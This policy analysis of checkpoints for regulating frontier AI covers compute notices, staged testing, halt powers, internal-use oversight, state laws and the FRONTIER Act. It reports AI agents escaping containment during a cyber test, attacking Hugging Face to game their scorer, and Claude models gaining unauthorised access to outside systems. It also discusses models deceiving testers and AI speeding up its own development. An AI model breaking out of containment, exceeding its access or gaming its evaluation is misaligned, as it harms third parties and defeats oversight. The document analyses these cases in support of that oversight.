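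The notice mainly covers the model's size, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but not whether it will be dangerous. If a developer doesn't give notice and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model itself. But finding out may be difficult. Heim and colleagues objected in 2024 that neither the EU's law nor the American rules of the time had practical means of detecting violations, such as random inspections.

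The American rules came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to describe the training, how they protected it and the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Companies did not need permission to continue. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The American reports would have given the government more information about security and testing than the EU notice does, but the EU's duty is set in legislation, which a new president or commissioner cannot cancel alone.

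### Testing a model while it grows

A size report cannot answer whether a model is dangerous, so some proposals add tests during training. The most detailed is a flowchart known as the Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint, by the AI governance researcher Shahar Avin. Avin, in *AI Regulation*, takes a developer through these steps:

1. The compute provider checks whether the developer is on a sanctions list, and refuses to serve it if so.
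2. The developer classifies the planned model by the risks of its expected abilities. Other laws deal with low-risk models, and training a very high-risk model is a serious crime.
3. For a high-risk model, the developer needs permission, through a licence from the national regulator or a recognised form of peer review.
4. The developer assesses the risks of the particular model. An auditor reviews the assessment, which goes to the regulator, and looks for very high risks that the permission process missed.
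5. The developer trains a "minimal viable model", which outside testers evaluate and the developer logs with the regulator.
6. The developer trains larger models step by step until it reaches the target size. It sends saved copies to the testers and logs them with the regulator.
7. The developer chooses uses for the model and designs further training for them. An outside auditor examines the design before the training begins.

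If the model shows unexpected risky behaviour at step 5, 6 or 7, development stops. The developer reports to the regulator, publishes an alert similar to a cybersecurity warning and funds research into the behaviour.

The permission at step 3 applies to the developer, while the assessment at step 4 covers a single model. A careful company would not have to prove its competence again for every run, but it would still have to notify the regulator of each one. Much of the scheme needs rules and institutions that did not exist when Avin drew it up, including risk thresholds, a licensing body and investigators who could find unlicensed runs.

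Steps 5 and 6 rely on small models to give warning about large ones. For one quantity, this works well. Developers train several small models in the same way, measure the loss of each and fit a curve:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, and the developer estimates a and b from the small runs. If b is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the removable part of the loss, L − E, by about a fifth. A removable loss of 0.50 at 10^23 FLOP would then fall to about 0.40 at 10^24 and 0.32 at 10^25. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

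Loss can fall smoothly while performance on a task jumps. Suppose hacking into a network takes 20 steps in a row and the model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Testers who gave the 80% model 50 attempts would more likely than not see no successes. They could detect the improvement by scoring each step separately, but only if they already knew which steps to test.

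A saved copy can also look weaker than the finished model for reasons other than size. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which reduces the loss further, and a copy from the middle of a run has had neither this step nor post-training. Testers can do some quick post-training on the copy themselves, but probably not as well as the developer will. Avin also lists the danger, which the blueprint does not address, that a model might begin to deceive its testers between one step and the next with no earlier sign.

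Smaller steps would leave less room for surprises but cost more. If the developer trains a separate model at each tenfold increase in compute, the smaller models together add about 11% to the compute of the final run. With fourfold steps, they add about 33%. Saved copies of a single run need no extra training, so testing them more often mainly requires more time from testers and staff.

### Stopping a run

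Evaluation during training is of limited use if nobody can act on a bad result. Several proposals from 2026 would give the US government power to intervene, but they differ in what it would have to show first. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats support, it would only have to show that a laboratory lacked a permit. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI work and decide what counts as advanced. Laboratories would have to give the department access to their data centres and computer systems, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

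The SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), takes a more gradual approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a developer. The department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. Proving that a company had used too much compute would be easier than proving that its half-trained model had become capable too quickly. Most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim calls a very long wait given the pace of AI.

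Other proposals are broader or less specific about training. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In a legislative outline that November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included a power to block risky training.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a pause on self-improving AI could be enforced without a clear definition of the term. It is unclear, for example, whether a company would break the rule by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. A limit on the compute of a single run avoids this problem, but a company could still improve its models through better methods.

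Developers also have reason to worry about sending a saved copy to an outside laboratory, because the copy contains much of the value of the finished model and could be stolen from there. Testers could instead query the copy on the developer's own machines, which reduces the risk of theft but gives the developer more influence over what the testers see. Avin lists investment in this kind of confidential access as one of the blueprint's prerequisites. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing its data, but this still needs research.

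Halting a training run can be expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over a 30-day review. But the run can continue while testers examine a saved copy of the model, and stop only if they find a problem. If the run stops, the developer loses time but keeps the completed training, because it can restart from the copy. It can use the chips for other work in the meantime. The delay may still hurt the developer more than the rent does if a competitor releases a similar model first.

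Companies might also respond by moving their training abroad. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The November export rule shows American controls can reach chips in foreign data centres, and a similar rule could in principle make complying with halt orders a condition of using them. Enforcement would be imperfect. The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Hashim and colleagues describe angry hearings in Congress in December over Nvidia chips that reached China through the company Megaspeed.

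The hardest objection to answer is that a model's abilities are uncertain before training ends. An authority that stops a run based on a forecast may block a harmless model, and the developer will struggle to prove the forecast wrong without finishing the run. Because a pause is reversible, an authority could reasonably require less evidence for a short pause than for a permanent ban. That helps with false alarms, but not with a model that seems safe in every test until its last weeks of training. The developer would still have to test that model again before using it.

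### What an authority could learn, and at what cost

| Point | What an authority could learn | What it would still not know | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from compute providers | Who is probably training a large model, and roughly how much compute it uses | The data, the safety tests and the model's abilities | Low, since most of the work falls on the provider |
| Training data | The sources, the legal basis for using them and what the developer filtered out | What the model will learn from the rest | Moderate paperwork, and some risk to trade secrets |
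| Notice of a run | The planned size and timing | Whether the model will be dangerous | Very low |
| Small trial models | How loss falls with compute, and early signs of risky behaviour | Abilities that appear only in larger models or after post-training | About 11% more compute with tenfold steps |
| Saved copies | What the unfinished model can already do | What the remaining training will add | Staff time and security risk, plus idle chips if the run has to wait |

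The easiest checks mostly show how large a training run is, while finding evidence that a model is dangerous requires access to it. An authority with few testers could therefore require developers to report every large run, compare the reports with the compute provider's records, and test saved copies of the model from only the most worrying runs. This approach would still miss small but capable models.

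## Checkpoints on a developer's own use of unreleased models

A check at release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs while a developer uses a model internally. During that time, the model may attack an outside computer system, someone may steal its weights, or it may help build a stronger successor that nobody outside the company has examined.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test gave each AI agent a program to break into. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without open access to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days,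 and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release check would not have covered it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale, but in the test it ran without the safeguards that customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. A model that looks safe as a product can therefore be much more dangerous in the laboratory.

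OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs |
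| July 7 | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype |

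OpenAI took 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access noted in the table to connect its agents with the break-in. The restart on July 7 is the clearest point at which an outside authority could have intervened, because OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over part of its research system. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, so a duty to report would have helped only if staff had recognised what they were seeing.

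OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaw on July 6, as security researchers normally do. Reporting the behaviour of the agents that found it was a much less settled practice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

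Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

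METR's investigation also shows how much outsiders can learn when a company voluntarily gives them access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

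However, OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It excluded the events in May, the later attack on its own infrastructure and the quality of its response, and it could redact anything that was not public. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report omits the prompt it gave the agents. An authority with legal powers could have demanded the prompt and chosen what to examine. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* proposed giving investigators access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes, and legally requiring companies to accept it after sufficiently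 serious incidents.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Internal use can also create risk without any accident. If unreleased models do much of the work of building their successors, abilities may grow faster than anyone can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

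METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

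METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. By this simple arithmetic, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

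Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a description of what makes research faster could help competitors speed up theirs. But the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so the public has to take one of the most important conclusions on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. An authority that could keep secrets would solve part of the problem by examining the evidence without passing it to competitors.

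### Notices and risk reports

The lightest check would be a notice before a developer puts a new model into wide internal use. The developer would tell an authority what the model can do, how many people or agents will use it, which systems it can reach and who can switch it off. Filing the notice would take little work, and the authority would learn that the model exists. Wide use is hard to define, however. A threshold based on the number of agents would have covered the ExploitGym run. One based on the number of employees would not have, nor would one based on permitted internet access, because OpenAI did not intend the agents to have any. Developers would therefore also need a duty to report containment failures.

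Periodic risk reports do not depend on a triggering event. A developer would assess all its internal systems every few months, including those that changed gradually. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state. Anthropic publishes fuller reports, and METR's reviews of two of them suggest that reports are much more useful when someone can challenge them.

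METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

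The public version of that August report also sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two. An authority that received only the public version would not have known this either.

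Periodic reports can also be too slow. A company that reported every February and August would have filed nothing between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in May and the public disclosure in July.

An authority also has to get each report to someone who can act on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse for this, limited to systems that developers use internally. Company evaluators, hired testers, independent researchers and government laboratories would all be able to report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors.

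The clearinghouse would rank each report by severity, based on how much damage the system could do, whether the problem was confirmed, and whether other laboratories might have it too. It would send the report to one of four working groups, on cyber threats, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would have a prepared plan, such as isolating a network or withdrawing a model's access, and could take the most extreme cases to the US National Security Council. The groups would include government evaluators and outside experts. Company staff could take part in rotation but would have to step aside when they had a conflict of interest.

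Mehta also wants safeguards to increase with a model's potential for damage, in the way that banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. One of the measures is:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous systems, and R is its reach into other systems, scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most widely deployed ones. A model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.01 has a score of about 2.9 × 10^23. If its agents escaped and their reach rose to 0.5, the score would be 50 times as high. The score depends on how well a company thinks it has isolated its agents, so the ExploitGym agents would have had a low score until they broke out. Mehta sets a minimum for R so that a powerful model in isolation never counts as harmless, but the right minimum is hard to know in advance.

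A second measure adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail, and gives more weight to independent testers with good access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with access to the model's full internals counts as 1 and an hour with access only to its outputs counts as 0.2. For fully independent experts, 1,000 hours of output-only testing would therefore count as 200, while 300 hours with full access would count as 300. A third measure records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would mean tighter network isolation, fewer tools or more frequent audits.

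The clearinghouse would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate them, but neither can currently force a company to report AI incidents. A report from OpenAI to the cyber group after July 5 might have delayed the restart, but the company would have had to volunteer it before understanding how serious the problem was.

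### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These embedded evaluators could read internal messages, follow tests as they happen and ask staff about an alert on the day it appears, instead of waiting for the company to write a report. Someone with that access at OpenAI might have connected the activity in May with the alert in June.

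It is less certain that the evaluator could have done anything about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who also work inside the firms they oversee, and find that evaluators lack three things: payment that the firm cannot choose to withhold, a way to escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and the power to stop the firm from doing something. Without these powers, an evaluator can warn or publish, but the company may carry on. METR avoids part of the payment problem by refusing fees, but it still needs the company's permission for access.

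The White House chose a lighter approach. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control and audit for frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
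2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

OpenAI already had a form of the first layer in June. Its monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. An internal audit team or a board committee might have questioned that decision if the information had reached them.

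The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that skipped its outside audit would break a promise but face no fine, and none of the four layers sends evidence to a public authority. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

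Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stronger check that does not need a new law. Under their proposal, from October 2026, a laboratory would sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop actions would not report to the chief executive, and that power would cover a short published list, such as starting a training run above a compute threshold, releasing a model above a capability level or letting autonomous agents work outside an isolated test environment.

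For each new generation of models, the laboratory would also publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review agreed in advance. If building keeps getting faster and reviewing does not, the laboratory may start on the next model with unanswered questions about the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "review debt". They warn against treating the two figures as a safety score, because a long review can still be poor. Each laboratory would therefore publish a rule for what the review must settle before the next major step.

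Their precedent is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them before the United States had a central bank. Legislation later replaced this arrangement. But a company can refuse to sign a contract, or can define the actions that may be stopped so narrowly that the list never applies. An overseer with enough power may also fail to use it. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

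The contract would not automatically have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. Nobody at OpenAI asked to let the agents out, so a supervisor would have had no request to refuse. To stop the attack, the supervisor would have needed to see the alerts and have the power to block a restart after a containment failure. Such a contract also remains a private arrangement rather than a regulatory checkpoint until a law requires it.

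### A wait before the next model

Amodei asked for legislation on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- **Testing and auditing:** outsiders would test the models and check the company's work.
- **Embedded evaluators:** the access that Anthropic offers voluntarily would become part of the law.
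- **Speed limits:** these would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the law would slow the advance of the most capable models.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The wait is much narrower than a pause, because a company could continue research with its older models and would lose only the new model's extra speed. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as unaided work and the new one would make it three times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company completes 180 days' worth of unaided research, which would have taken 60 days with the new model, so the wait delays its research by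 30 days. A larger jump in ability would cause a longer delay.

The wait would also limit how often AI could speed up its own development. If each generation had to wait before helping with the next, a 90-day rule would allow about four such steps a year and a 60-day rule about six, however fast the models became. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, so a review of similar depth could fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. OpenAI took 55 days to understand its own incident, which would fit into either wait but leave only five days to spare in the shorter one.

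A developer could avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps, none of which made it "much stronger". Comparing each version with the last one an authority reviewed, instead of the last one built, would close this gap. Defining what counts as helping would still be difficult, and Lorica's question about coding agents that improve training software applies here too. An authority would need access to internal records to check whether a company was keeping a new model away from research.

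The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. The concern is plausible, since a rich laboratory can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. The wait could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how the law defined a much stronger model. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, a smaller competitor would have to wait after every large improvement, even while catching up. If it compared each model with the best one already in use anywhere, the wait would mostly affect the leaders, including Anthropic.

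## Disclosure or approval before release

Lawmakers can require disclosure and leave the decision to release a model to its developer, or they can require an authority's approval before release. California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure. The main bill in Congress would add outside evaluators and an emergency power to stop a model.

### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously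 injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially changed frontier model. They must publish it before or at release, so the state may have no time to read it first. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

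A large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to replace most of the text, including the ban, with wording close to California's. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's law on internal use. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and collect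 information about who owns them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois law, SB 315, resembles the other two, but IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent third-party audits as its main distinguishing feature. An auditor can check things that a published report cannot prove, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes. In California, the state would usually need an investigation or a whistleblower to find this out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but gives the state no power to test a model itself.

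These laws also let companies set much of their own standard, so a developer that promises little can keep its promises and still release a dangerous model. The report that GovAI researchers wrote with the Carnegie Endowment and others defends this approach by citing an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The report adds that California still needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a way to deal with AI that automates its own development.

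Anthropic supported SB 53 because the company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. However, Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules that went beyond transparency.

### The licensing proposals

Approval was the more prominent idea in 2023. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of ability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. Congress passed neither proposal, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government later began opposing state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that it would hold back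 development.

The idea returned in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft that would require federal safety evaluations of advanced AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that senior officials also considered mandatory licensing modelled on drug approval. The White House instead chose a voluntary review of models' cyber abilities. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", citing the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 that June. It objects that the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. A formal approval law would at least have to specify who decides and on what evidence.

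### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Supporters of licensing often point to the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on them. They warn that simply copying the FDA's model would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and responsibility for one system is spread over many companies.

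A drug has a fixed formula, and its maker needs further permission for major changes. A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and filters as well as its weights, as OpenAI's repeat of the ExploitGym test showed. Approving only the weights would therefore provide little assurance about the product, but an approval covering the whole product could stop applying after the next update.

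The speed of AI progress makes this problem worse. The FDA usually aims to review a new active ingredient in ten months, after an initial check of about two months. Frontier models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. At that pace, they would gain almost 12 points in ten months, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. Anthropic produced two successors to Fable 5 within six months of releasing it.

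Drug trials also have agreed endpoints. A trial of a blood-pressure tablet measures blood pressure, and the company can settle that measure and the number of patients with the FDA before the trial starts. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and experts do not agree on which results would show that it is safe enough. Its worst harms might also fall on people who never used it. A drug trial can detect side effects because they happen to the patients in the trial, but nobody can run a trial in which a model helps start a real epidemic.

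The comparison with drugs works better for distribution. A drug company controls its supply and can recall a batch, though some patients will already have taken it. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from every user at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A mistaken approval is therefore less harmful for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, although an attacker may need only a few days to do serious damage.

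Regulators could still require approval before release. The FDA already allows manufacturers of medical devices that use AI to get certain future changes approved in advance, along with the method for testing them. A similar permit for a language model could cover small updates but require a new review if the developer removed a safeguard or gave the model access to new tools. A developer could also start with a small group of monitored users and expand as evidence accumulated, much as drug trials move from dozens of people to thousands.

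Approval also gives companies a strong reason to produce good evidence, because they cannot sell a model without it. Under a disclosure law, a company that publishes weak evidence can still release its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, emphasises the incentive created by approval in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommends the FDA's practice of making developers prove safety and give the regulator access to evidence throughout development.

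The usual objection to requiring approval before release is that agencies become too cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a public inquiry, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug rarely know it. An AI regulator would be under the same pressure, and the delay and paperwork would burden smaller developers more than the largest laboratories.

Assessments could also be scheduled separately from releases. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers regular checks, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. Like periodic risk reports, these checks would cover unreleased models and gradual changes, but a company could release a model between checks.

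### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a revised bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

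| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report before or at release, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, hire a yearly auditor and send summaries on internal use, normally every three months |
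| Very large | Had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending tests cover some laboratories that California's revenue test would miss. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned $40 million in three years would still not count as large.

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The evaluator's review addresses the main weakness of the state disclosure laws. The evaluator decides whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. But the bill sets no equivalent of a clinical trial endpoint. Each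 evaluator proposes its own methods, and the Commerce Department decides whether they are adequate before granting a licence.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, supports this design because the methods can change as models do. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, also likes the competition between evaluators and the threat of losing a licence. Under the bill, an evaluator must lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful.

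An evaluator must report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that response is enough. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the evaluator's advice, though Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A poor report does not automatically delay a release, but the evaluator can start the process that leads to an emergency order and must refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

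The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
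3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it. The final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Before the final order, a court can hear only constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose a product for 45 days without an ordinary court considering whether the government was right. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

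The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harms it lists. The Secretary could argue that a model with dangerous abilities presents such a risk today, even if no attack is close. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. The courts would have to decide, and their ruling could determine whether the power is reserved for rare emergencies or works more like a release check.

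Under this bill, Commerce could raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold by regulation but could not lower it as algorithms improve. The many recent Claude models below the threshold would need no report, and Commerce generally could not suspend them unless they were modified or derived versions of a model already under an order.

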